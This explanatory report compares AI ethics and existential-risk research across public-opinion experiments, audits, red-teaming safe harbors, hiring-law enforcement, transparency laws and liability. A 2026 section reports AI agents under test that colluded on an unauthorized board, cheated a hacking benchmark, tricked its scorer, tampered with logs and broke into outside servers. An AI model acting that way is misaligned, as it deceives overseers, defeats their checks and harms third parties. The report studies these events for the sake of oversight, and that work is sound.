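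Fake videos might become so common that people stop believing real news. Automated surveillance might let a government silence the journalists who would have exposed its mistakes, while a few companies take over services that public agencies used to run. If a cyberattack then shut down the electricity supply, the government would tell people where to find water and medicine, but half of them would think the message was fake, and the only company that could restore the network would have no duty to do so. None of the earlier harms would threaten civilization alone, but together they would make the blackout much worse.

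If this is right, some work at Georgetown's privacy center or AI Now is also work on existential risk. This would affect funding too, because a scholar of disinformation would have a stronger case that a project meets Coefficient Giving's requirement of relevance to global catastrophe.

The argument also has weaknesses. Gradual harms give people time to respond, as Vermont did when it stopped face recognition searches of license photos. Civilizations have recovered from terrible losses, so a collapse would have to be unusually deep to be existential. Nobody knows how much harm would cause such a collapse, so its probability is no easier to estimate than that of a sudden takeover. If every present harm counts as a contribution to extinction, the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do first.

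It shows that a person can worry about human survival without believing in superintelligence. It also gives both sides reason to care about resilience measures such as backup systems and trustworthy public information.

### Does talk of extinction make people worry less about present harms?

The *distraction claim* is that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or policy away from present harms. In 2023 many people asserted it and many others denied it, mostly without evidence. Richards and colleagues at least described how the distraction might happen: governments pass only so many laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy one another's concerns, so a whole society can end up focused on the same problem.

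Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, make a narrower version of the claim. They take long-term risks seriously but think superintelligence and artificial general intelligence get too much attention when existing highly capable models need governing.

The best test so far concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*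 so that the writing style would be the same for every topic.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms is the test of the distraction claim:

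| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction stories distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, which reduces the chance of mistaking luck for an effect, only the +0.18 was statistically significant. In all groups of the third study, people also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

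The −0.42 deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. It only just missed significance after the correction, and it is the result an ethics researcher would most fear, because people who had read about extinction thought that bias or job losses would matter less. The larger third study didn't reproduce it, but the two studies aren't fully comparable. Participants in the second rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while those in the third rated all of them. The experiments make a large effect on concern unlikely, but they don't exclude a small effect on how serious present harms seem.

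They also tested only brief exposure, and reading five headlines once is very different from hearing about extinction for months while other stories disappear from the news. The ratings also let people score every risk highly, without the choices legislators face when they have limited time for bills. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

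*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a forum post, uses the experiments to argue more broadly that people should normally assume that claims of distraction are false. It also notes that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so any bias on her part would probably have favored the critics. An informal survey of 82 people also supports the post's conclusion, though only weakly because the sample is so small. Respondents who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias, and those asked about safety first were more supportive of policies against bias.

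Attention to present harms may even help build support for addressing catastrophic risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. Several of them work for organizations that try to mobilize people about AI, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. Their result still suggests that anyone who wants public support for rules on frontier models might do well to start with present harms.

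### Money and legislative time

Concern about existential risk might take more than public concern away from present harms. The events of 2023 offer some evidence about these other effects, since the pause letter and the extinction statement both received enormous publicity.

American policymakers remained interested in present harms that year. President Biden's October executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights and deepfakes. Google searches for "AI ethics" and for the AI Now Institute were higher after the spring than before. In August the Ford Foundation made new grants to two organizations that study present harms, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute, and foundations have promised far more since.

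Britain's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with other harms. That division of labor is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but a summit of prime ministers and company heads usually attracts more attention than a standing committee.

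None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in all kinds of AI risk rose after ChatGPT appeared, so present harms could have gained attention, but less than they otherwise would have. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so the grants of August 2023 may reflect decisions made before the letters. When Britain's AI institute dropped bias from its agenda in 2025, the government cited security, so it is hard to tell whether fear of extinction played a part.

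The British debate of 2026 is a more recent example. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) portrays legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. By October, pressure for a law on frontier AI had grown. But Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to train the models there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought this overstated the law, since a developer who copies material without a license risks a lawsuit but is probably not committing a crime. The minister was reluctant to legislate at all, so on this evidence the two causes were not competing for a place in the government's schedule.

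The two sides are more likely to compete once a government has agreed to act and must decide what a bill should cover. Whether their worries about AI then complement each other or conflict may depend on the proposal. A duty to report serious incidents could serve both sides, but a licensing rule that leaves only a few developers might reduce racing while increasing the corporate power that ethics researchers fear.

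The word "distraction" also implies that attention to extinction is misplaced. Whether it is depends on how likely extinction is, so anyone who makes the distraction claim still has to argue about probability. Even a perfect experiment that found a large shift in attention would not show whether the shift was a mistake.

### What the agents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organizations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in August, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

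The best account of the first incident comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI (beSpacific, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In his summary of the findings, which has the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent refused to join because it had concluded that another's actions were malicious.

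On Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, the incident involved current capabilities, had immediate impacts, and is as certain as anything in the field, but it was not extreme, since nobody died. So critics can no longer call it speculation that AI agents might cooperate against their operators' wishes and attack outsiders, though they can still call extinction speculative. Agents that cheat on a test are very different from agents that try to rule the world, although safety researchers have long predicted that a system might do great damage in pursuit of a trivial goal.

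Suppose that before the incident, one researcher thought there was a 10% chance that controlling advanced AI would prove very hard, and another thought there was a 60% chance. If they agree that such an incident is four times as likely when control is hard as when it isn't, the first should raise that estimate to 31% and the second to 86%. Both would then be much closer to the safety view, but they would still disagree. Neither figure is the probability of extinction, which also depends on many other things, including whether people respond.

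Those who blame companies can claim the same incident as evidence. ABC News reports that people had disabled some of the models' safeguards for the tests. According to the Ukrainian news report *Екзистенційні страхи формують дебати щодо штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI has admitted that it could have reacted sooner and that its staff did not act on signs that the models had left their test environment. This weakens the argument that people will intervene at each checkpoint, because the agents reached one in July and the people in charge missed it. The incident also makes it harder to separate the problem of uncontrolled systems from that of unaccountable companies, because it needed both.

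In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that unless companies spent more time on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported a surge in fears that AI could wipe out humanity. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) took Anthropic's warning seriously but did not want it used as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China. That position would have been harder to find in 2023, when people who distrusted the companies mostly dismissed the risk as well.

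Two groups of Oxford researchers also responded. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) called for better tools to measure how safe advanced AI is, which would let both sides rely on more than guesses. A month later, on October 20, Mittelstadt and Wachter's *AI's existential crisis* called on the public to demand more than promises of growth. In 2023 Mittelstadt and Wachter had treated Hinton's warning as one in a long line of similar alarms, but now they used the companies' warnings as a reason to ask more of the companies.

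They can make that argument without believing the warnings. If a company's product could end humanity, as the company claims, the public has every reason to insist on oversight. The public also has good reason to do so if the claim is false, because the company has been frightening people while asking for their money and data.

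## How have the two sides worked together on audits and transparency?

Almost everything the public knows about a commercial AI system comes from the company that built it or the organization that uses it. Researchers on both sides want outsiders to be able to check this information. Outsiders need to know who applied for a job and how the hiring software treated them to find out whether it discriminates. Testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon requires questioning it at length, preferably with its safeguards turned off, and seeing the results of the company's own tests. A company can refuse to give outsiders either kind of access, and it can close the accounts of people who test its product without permission.

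Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found so few papers that bridge the two fields, list jointly designed evaluations and standards among the signs of real bridging. They consider it only coexistence when the work is split, with one group on fairness and another on alignment. Much of the best-known work on audits and transparency falls short of real bridging by that standard, because it comes from one side and happens to be useful to the other.

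### Making developers prove their claims

In April 2019 a group of researchers held a workshop on how AI developers could back up their promises with evidence. By then more than 80 organizations had published principles for AI, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether anyone was following them. The resulting report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), made ten recommendations for checking claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. One was to set up a task force to work out how to conduct and pay for third-party audits. Another was to offer "bias and safety bounties," which are rewards for people who find flaws in a system. Software companies already offered such rewards for security bugs.

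They thought an auditor could be a government-backed body with the power to punish, a set of agencies checking AI within government, or a private expert organization. A company could also audit itself and publish some of the results. They left open who should pay. One idea was a "regulatory market," in which a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a certain level of safety, and private bodies compete to design the oversight that achieves it. They wanted private audits to add to government regulation, not replace it.

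The report has 59 authors. Its five lead authors worked mainly at OpenAI, at Cambridge's CSER and CFI, and at the Montreal research institute Mila. Others came from FHI, CSET, Google and RAND. None listed AI Now, Georgetown's privacy center or Berkeley's Labor Center as an affiliation, but the report did draw on work from that side. It recommended building on documentation that ethics researchers had designed for models and datasets, discussed algorithmic impact assessments, and praised work on internal audits by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others. The report served both sides, but its authors came mostly from catastrophic-risk centers and technology companies. That may explain a gap the report acknowledges. It focused on whether a developer's claims are true, which is a separate question from whether the developer consults the people its systems affect or gives them any recourse.

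### Who picks the auditor, and who pays?

Two years later Raji, at Berkeley, and three Stanford researchers asked what other industries could teach AI about audits. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 kinds of audits and inspections, from nursing homes to children's toys. A *first-party* audit is one that a company conducts on itself, and a *second-party* audit is one by a customer or someone the customer hires. A *third-party* auditor is supposed to be independent, but in many of these schemes the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

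The evidence suggests that auditors' independence matters a great deal. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the factory did. Car owners who can choose an inspector tend to choose a lenient one. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were easier on firms they had inspected before. Even honest inspectors can disagree. Food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions differed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, although training and peer review made them more consistent.

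Some audits of hiring software had already proved weak. The vendor Pymetrics helped decide what its auditors would ask. HireVue's auditors reviewed documents about one of its job assessments but didn't independently test the company's data or models, and reading the results required signing a nondisclosure agreement. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may differ little from a self-audit if the company picks the auditor, sets the scope and can ignore the findings.

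They propose an oversight board to vet auditors and set rules, a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, and a registry with at least a summary of every audit. They also favor having a regulator choose the auditor or pay it through a central fund. Companies wouldn't have to reveal all their secrets. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests face recognition software through an interface that protects the vendors' models.

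But expert testers can miss a problem that outsiders find. For years the institute's tests did not measure differences between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues say this changed in 2019, after an outside audit called Gender Shades. Tests then showed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Georgetown's privacy center also claims credit for the change, and the audit and the center may well have both contributed.

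*Outsider Oversight* belongs to the present-harms side. Its supporters included the Algorithmic Justice League, which conducted Gender Shades, and its AI examples concern bias, policing, housing and hiring. None of its authors is from a catastrophic-risk center. Its advice probably applies even better to frontier models, because they have so few developers that an auditor who offends one loses a large part of the market. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders unusually good access to evidence inside OpenAI, but only briefly and with the company's permission.

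### How much can an auditor see?

An auditor who can only type questions into a chatbot learns much less than one who can open it up. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to the auditor's inputs | Standard tests and attempts to get past safeguards |
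| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | More efficient attacks |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any procedure on the model, but not to copy it | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
| White-box | The whole model, including its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training | Retraining it and studying its inner workings |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Tracing a problem to its source and checking the company's methods |

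Suppose a model refuses every question about making viruses more dangerous. An auditor with black-box access can keep rewording the questions, but failing to get an answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. With white-box access, the auditor can also give the model a little extra training to stop it refusing. If it then answers well, it already had the knowledge, and someone who stole the model could extract that knowledge too.

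Better access also helps auditors find discrimination. A hiring tool might pass a simple statistical test while relying on a biased pattern that the test misses. A vendor that knows the test could adjust the tool's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with access to the training data might be able to trace where the pattern came from.

Companies worry about leaks, and a stolen frontier model would be dangerous as well as expensive. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work through a restricted interface or in a secure room, under legal duties like those in other audited industries. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, but Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

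*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the legal *minimum*. It lets an auditor test the actual system, works for any kind of model and reveals few trade secrets, while wider access could harm a company's competitive position or help an attacker. The two papers seem opposed but are compatible, since this one is about the access every auditor should get and the other is about what a rigorous audit needs. How much access is enough also depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer. For example, an auditor can tell fairly well whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike by submitting thousands of matched job applications, without ever looking inside the tool.

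Casper and his 20 co-authors came mostly from the safety side or from technical departments. They include three people at Apollo Research, two at GovAI, and Max Tegmark of MIT, a founder of the Future of Life Institute. But they published at FAccT, an ethics conference, where the paper had to satisfy reviewers, and they relied on Raji's earlier work for a list of what makes audits weak: poor access, but also problems with scope, independence, professionalism and disclosure. This connects the two sides more closely than a passing citation would, though the researchers whose criteria they borrowed were not co-authors.

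### Protecting people who test without permission

Researchers do many useful tests outside formal audits. A researcher opens an ordinary account, finds that a chatbot gives racist advice or instructions for a weapon, and publishes the result. In early 2024, this could violate the terms of service of most leading AI companies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied protected work, and did not refund the artist's subscriptions.

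Losing an account can stop all a researcher's other work on the same model, so researchers may avoid the tests most likely to annoy a company. Longpre and colleagues heard in informal discussions that some people chose less sensitive problems or shared their findings only with friends. These discussions can't show how common this is, and they leave out anyone who was too worried to start such research.

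Lawsuits are a rarer but more expensive risk. In the United States, a company might argue that a researcher who got around a model's safeguards had exceeded "authorized access" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It might also sue under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material.

To reduce these risks, Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises in advance. A *legal safe harbor* is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow published rules. The company would declare such testing "authorized" under the hacking law, give up its copyright claim, and waive the terms of service that forbid the research. A *technical safe harbor* is a promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts, or at least to restore them quickly after a fair appeal.

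In return, researchers would have much the same duties as people who look for security bugs. They would test only the systems covered by the rules, avoid harming users, and stop if they came across other people's private data. They would report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days, so the company could fix it first. After that they could publish, although the rules could be stricter for the most dangerous flaws.

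It is hard to tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve people in advance and give them traceable access, as the University of Michigan has done for research on Meta's data. Alternatively, a company could wait until it suspends someone and then let an independent reviewer examine what the person did. That would let in unknown researchers but leave them less certain of protection. Either way, the company should not have the final say on what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic both had that say under their security research rules at the time.

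A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal charges. Generating some kinds of abusive images is illegal even as a test, so only a government could protect that work. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith *security* research, but it might not cover a researcher checking an AI model for racial bias or dangerous biological information.

The proposal had a quick but limited effect. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, according to the group's blog post, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues). It remained somewhat unclear which activities OpenAI meant to protect. The leading companies had also pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of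 American Scientists concluded in *Emerging Technology* that few had kept this pledge.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the safe harbor, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, but that number doesn't show how many came from each side. The paper's 23 authors were mostly at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Stanford, and none listed a catastrophic-risk center or one of the present-harms centers described earlier. Still, this may be the proposal the two sides share most evenly. The paper's examples range from hate speech and copyright to weapons of mass destruction, and it cites both Raji's work and *Frontier AI Regulation*. The same safe harbor would protect people testing for either kind of harm.

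### What happened when New York City required audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tools. The auditor calculates the impact ratio by race and sex.

Five months later, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers for the results and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, Wright and colleagues report in *Null Compliance* (2024). Nobody can tell from these counts how many employers broke the law. It applies only if a tool's score replaces human judgment or counts for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether that describes what they do. Two companies could use identical software and have different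 duties because one says its managers rely on the score less. An employer with no published audit might be breaking the law, be exempt, or not use such software at all. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to describe cases where the public can't tell which.

A larger search, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), also found few audits. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities spent hundreds of hours looking, and by November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500 had one, though over 98% use software to track applicants. The law doesn't cover all of that software. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record that would have shown whether a tool was improving.

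Of the 386 published ratios in the audits that Wright's team collected, 96% were above the 0.8 warning level. But an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, because the maximum fine is about $547,500 a year and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 40 applicants, all rejected, didn't state their sex. If they were all women, the tool selected 45 of 140 women, and the women's ratio is 0.64. If they were all men, it selected 50 of 140 men, and the men's ratio is 0.79. Either ratio would be a warning sign because it is below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data and found that many tools with acceptable ratios could fall below 0.8.

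Enforcement has been weak. The city waits for complaints, but applicants rarely know enough to file one. In December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's note to employers, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

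Both New York studies are about discrimination, but they are also useful to anyone designing audits of frontier models. Letting developers decide whether their models are dangerous enough to audit would repeat the city's worst mistake. So would making audits risky for honest companies. A company that looks for a dangerous ability and finds one has created evidence against itself, so a frontier developer might prefer not to look thoroughly.

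Some of New York City's problems would be easier to solve for frontier models. Thousands of employers use hiring tools, but there are few enough frontier developers that a regulator could notice a missing report. The city also put the duty on employers, who usually rent the software and can't give an auditor its training data. A frontier developer controls its own model and could provide that data.

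### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton created the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. It compares how much companies tell the public about the general-purpose models that other products build on, whereas an audit examines one system closely. A company's score is the number of disclosures it makes out of a list of 100.

In the latest edition of the list, 34 items cover what goes into a model, such as where the training data came from, what instructions were given to the people who prepared it, and how much computing power and energy the company used. Others cover the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks. The rest cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and for what. The team asks each company for a report, checks it against the list, and discusses the result with the company. If a company doesn't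 cooperate, the researchers collect what the company has published. They use an AI agent to find things they missed, and they review everything it finds.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report a sharp fall in the average score:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

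IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. The five companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

The drop from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates how much more secretive the industry became. In 2025 the team rewrote the list and made several items harder to satisfy, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The team also scored four companies for the first time, and they averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they explain roughly half of the fall. The 2024 rise was also partly due to a change in method, because companies could earn points that year by publishing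 new information in their reports to the team.

Still, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, more than a slightly stricter list would easily explain. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024.

The missing information matters to both sides. Ethics researchers have long asked about training data and the people who label it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. This should worry safety researchers, because a model may do well on a test simply by having seen the answers. Many companies publish long lists of risk evaluations but too little detail for anyone to repeat them.

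Most of the people who produce the index are computer scientists, not members of centers on either side. Its five advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu; Daniel Ho, who co-wrote *Outsider Oversight*; and Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team and is affiliated with Cambridge's Minderoo centre. None comes from a catastrophic-risk center. The index still serves both sides, since its list covers biased outputs and energy use as well as deliberate misuse.

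### From a voluntary index to state law

A low score may embarrass a company but has no other consequence, so supporters of transparency turned to legislation. Wan and colleagues write that their team's first index influenced the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and a US congressional bill, the Foundation Model Transparency Act, though this is the team's own account.

The link to California is easier to see because some of the same people were involved. After vetoing a safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Rishi Bommasani and Alexander Wan, who worked on the transparency index, helped write the group's report, as did Raji and Ho. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended more public disclosure,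 a system for reporting incidents, and protection for whistleblowers and for outsiders who test models. Researchers who had studied discrimination helped write this advice on frontier models, though the group's three leaders did not come from the catastrophic-risk centers.

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and describe what part outside evaluators played. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger.

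The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It covers help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their operators' control. A model that unfairly rejected 100,000 job applicants would fall outside it, however much the applicants lost. The transparency index asks for much more than the law does:

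| Information | Does the index ask for it? | Does SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of extreme risks | Yes, among other risks | Yes |
| Role of outside evaluators | Yes | Yes, in assessing catastrophic risk |
| Sources of training data | Yes | No, though a separate California law requires a summary |
| Instructions to data workers | Yes | No |
| Energy use | Yes | No |
| How people use the model and its economic effects | Yes | No |

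California's legislators also dropped a requirement for annual independent audits from an earlier version of SB 53. A company must say whether outsiders helped assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to involve any. The public therefore relies on much the same kind of self-reporting that the audit researchers criticized.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Like California's law, it addresses catastrophic harm, so the state doesn't require a bias audit from the developer of a frontier model that might be used to score résumés, though an employer in New York City may need one for a simple résumé scorer.

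Narrow laws have an advantage because developers find it harder to dispute a duty to prevent mass deaths than a duty to be fair. But researchers who want information about discrimination, labor or energy gained little from either law, even though some of them had helped argue for transparency.

### Where they still disagree

Researchers who study catastrophe usually want to audit the model and the company that built it. Those who study present harms want to audit the place where people use the model, because it can be harmless in one office and discriminatory in another. Funding reinforces this difference, since Coefficient Giving's governance call was open only to audits relevant to catastrophic risk. A joint audit could follow a single AI agent from the developer's tests to an office that uses it to decide benefit claims, and would need to check both whether the agent stays within its limits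 and whose claims it rejects.

The two sides also have reasons to want different auditors. Raji and colleagues would give access to journalists, law firms and community groups as well as academics, because academics tend to choose questions new enough to publish. Open access suits a search for bias but is riskier when a successful test produces instructions for a weapon, and safety researchers may prefer a few vetted experts in a secure room. If companies choose those experts, however, they can leave out their critics, a problem Longpre and colleagues already saw in companies' access programs. Access could depend on the danger of the test, so that anyone could look for discrimination but only vetted people could run the most hazardous biology tests.

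A deeper objection is that an audit can make a system look acceptable when critics want to ban it. Clearview AI, which built its face recognition database from photographs it collected online, claimed 100% accuracy for every demographic group under a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if true, this would not resolve the legal complaints about how the company got the photographs. Someone who thinks the police should not have the technology at all would see a better score as helping the company sell it. People who oppose building more powerful models have a similar reason to distrust safety audits, because a developer could treat a pass as permission to continue.

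Refusing to audit can also make bans harder to win, since they often depend on evidence of harm that only an inspection can provide. An audit's effect depends much on what happens when a system fails. New York City's law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the tool unless another law stops it.

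## How have the two sides worked together on liability and state law?

When an audit law sets no penalty for a bad result, people harmed by the AI system can still try to sue under liability law, which makes those who cause harm pay for it. Researchers who study present harms value liability mainly because it compensates people, while those who study catastrophic risk hope the prospect of huge damages will make developers careful before anything goes wrong.

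### Three kinds of liability and two cases

Suppose hiring software ranks older applicants lower for no good reason. Suppose also that an AI agent that one company is testing breaks into another company's servers and copies its data.

Under *negligence*, a victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. *Strict liability* removes the need to prove carelessness. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* *Product liability* makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for injuries it causes. If the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts require proof that a safer design was feasible, which again raises the question of care.

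| | Biased hiring tool | Agent that breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Did the vendor skip checks that a careful vendor would have made? | Did the developer test a skilled hacker in a leaky environment? |
| Strict liability | Did the tool cause the rejection? | Did the agent cause the damage? |
| Product liability | Was a less biased design feasible? | Was the agent defective, and was it a product at all? |

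In the United States, applicants mostly sue under discrimination statutes instead. They can often win without proving that anyone meant to discriminate, if a hiring practice hurts one group more than others and the employer can't justify it. But these statutes assume that the employer controls hiring from beginning to end. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that employers now rent tools they can't inspect, built on models they didn't train. *Operational Agency* (2026) would still hold employers responsible for adopting these tools, but it would hold vendors responsible too, because federal guidance had made the risk of algorithmic discrimination foreseeable.

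The break-in is harder to fit into these categories. Product liability normally covers things that a company sells or distributes, and an experimental agent may never have left the laboratory. Strict liability for dangerous activities, such as using dynamite or keeping tigers, applies when there is a high risk of *physical* harm even if everyone is careful, so stolen data might not count. That leaves negligence, which is the hardest of the three to prove.

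*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict and product liability are easiest to apply when a person uses AI purely as a tool. When a person and an AI agent have planned something together over many steps, a court may need to reconstruct who decided what. If the record is missing, strict liability is better for victims.

### Hidden evidence and small losses

The best-known American test of liability for hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiffs say AI features in Workday's software, which it sells to more than 11,500 organizations, screened out applicants because of race, sex, age or disability. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

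Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that recruiters at each employer made the decisions. The data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages, so their expert didn't analyze age. Workday also says applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a biased tool changes how often people are rejected, not what a rejection looks like. The judge will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

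Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the age claim would break up into individual suits if Workday wins. Suppose an unfair screening lowers each person's chance of getting a job worth $50,000 by 2 percentage points. The average loss is $1,000, far less than an expert witness would charge. The total for 15,000 people is $15 million, enough that a law firm can afford to take the case.

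Scholars who study present harms have described this problem for years. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) calls it a "resource-information asymmetry" because claimants bear the burden of proof but have less money, expertise and knowledge of the model than the company. Under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, they may also have to show that a less discriminatory alternative to the model exists. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) warns that the cost of expert analysis could rule out all but the best-funded or most obvious cases.

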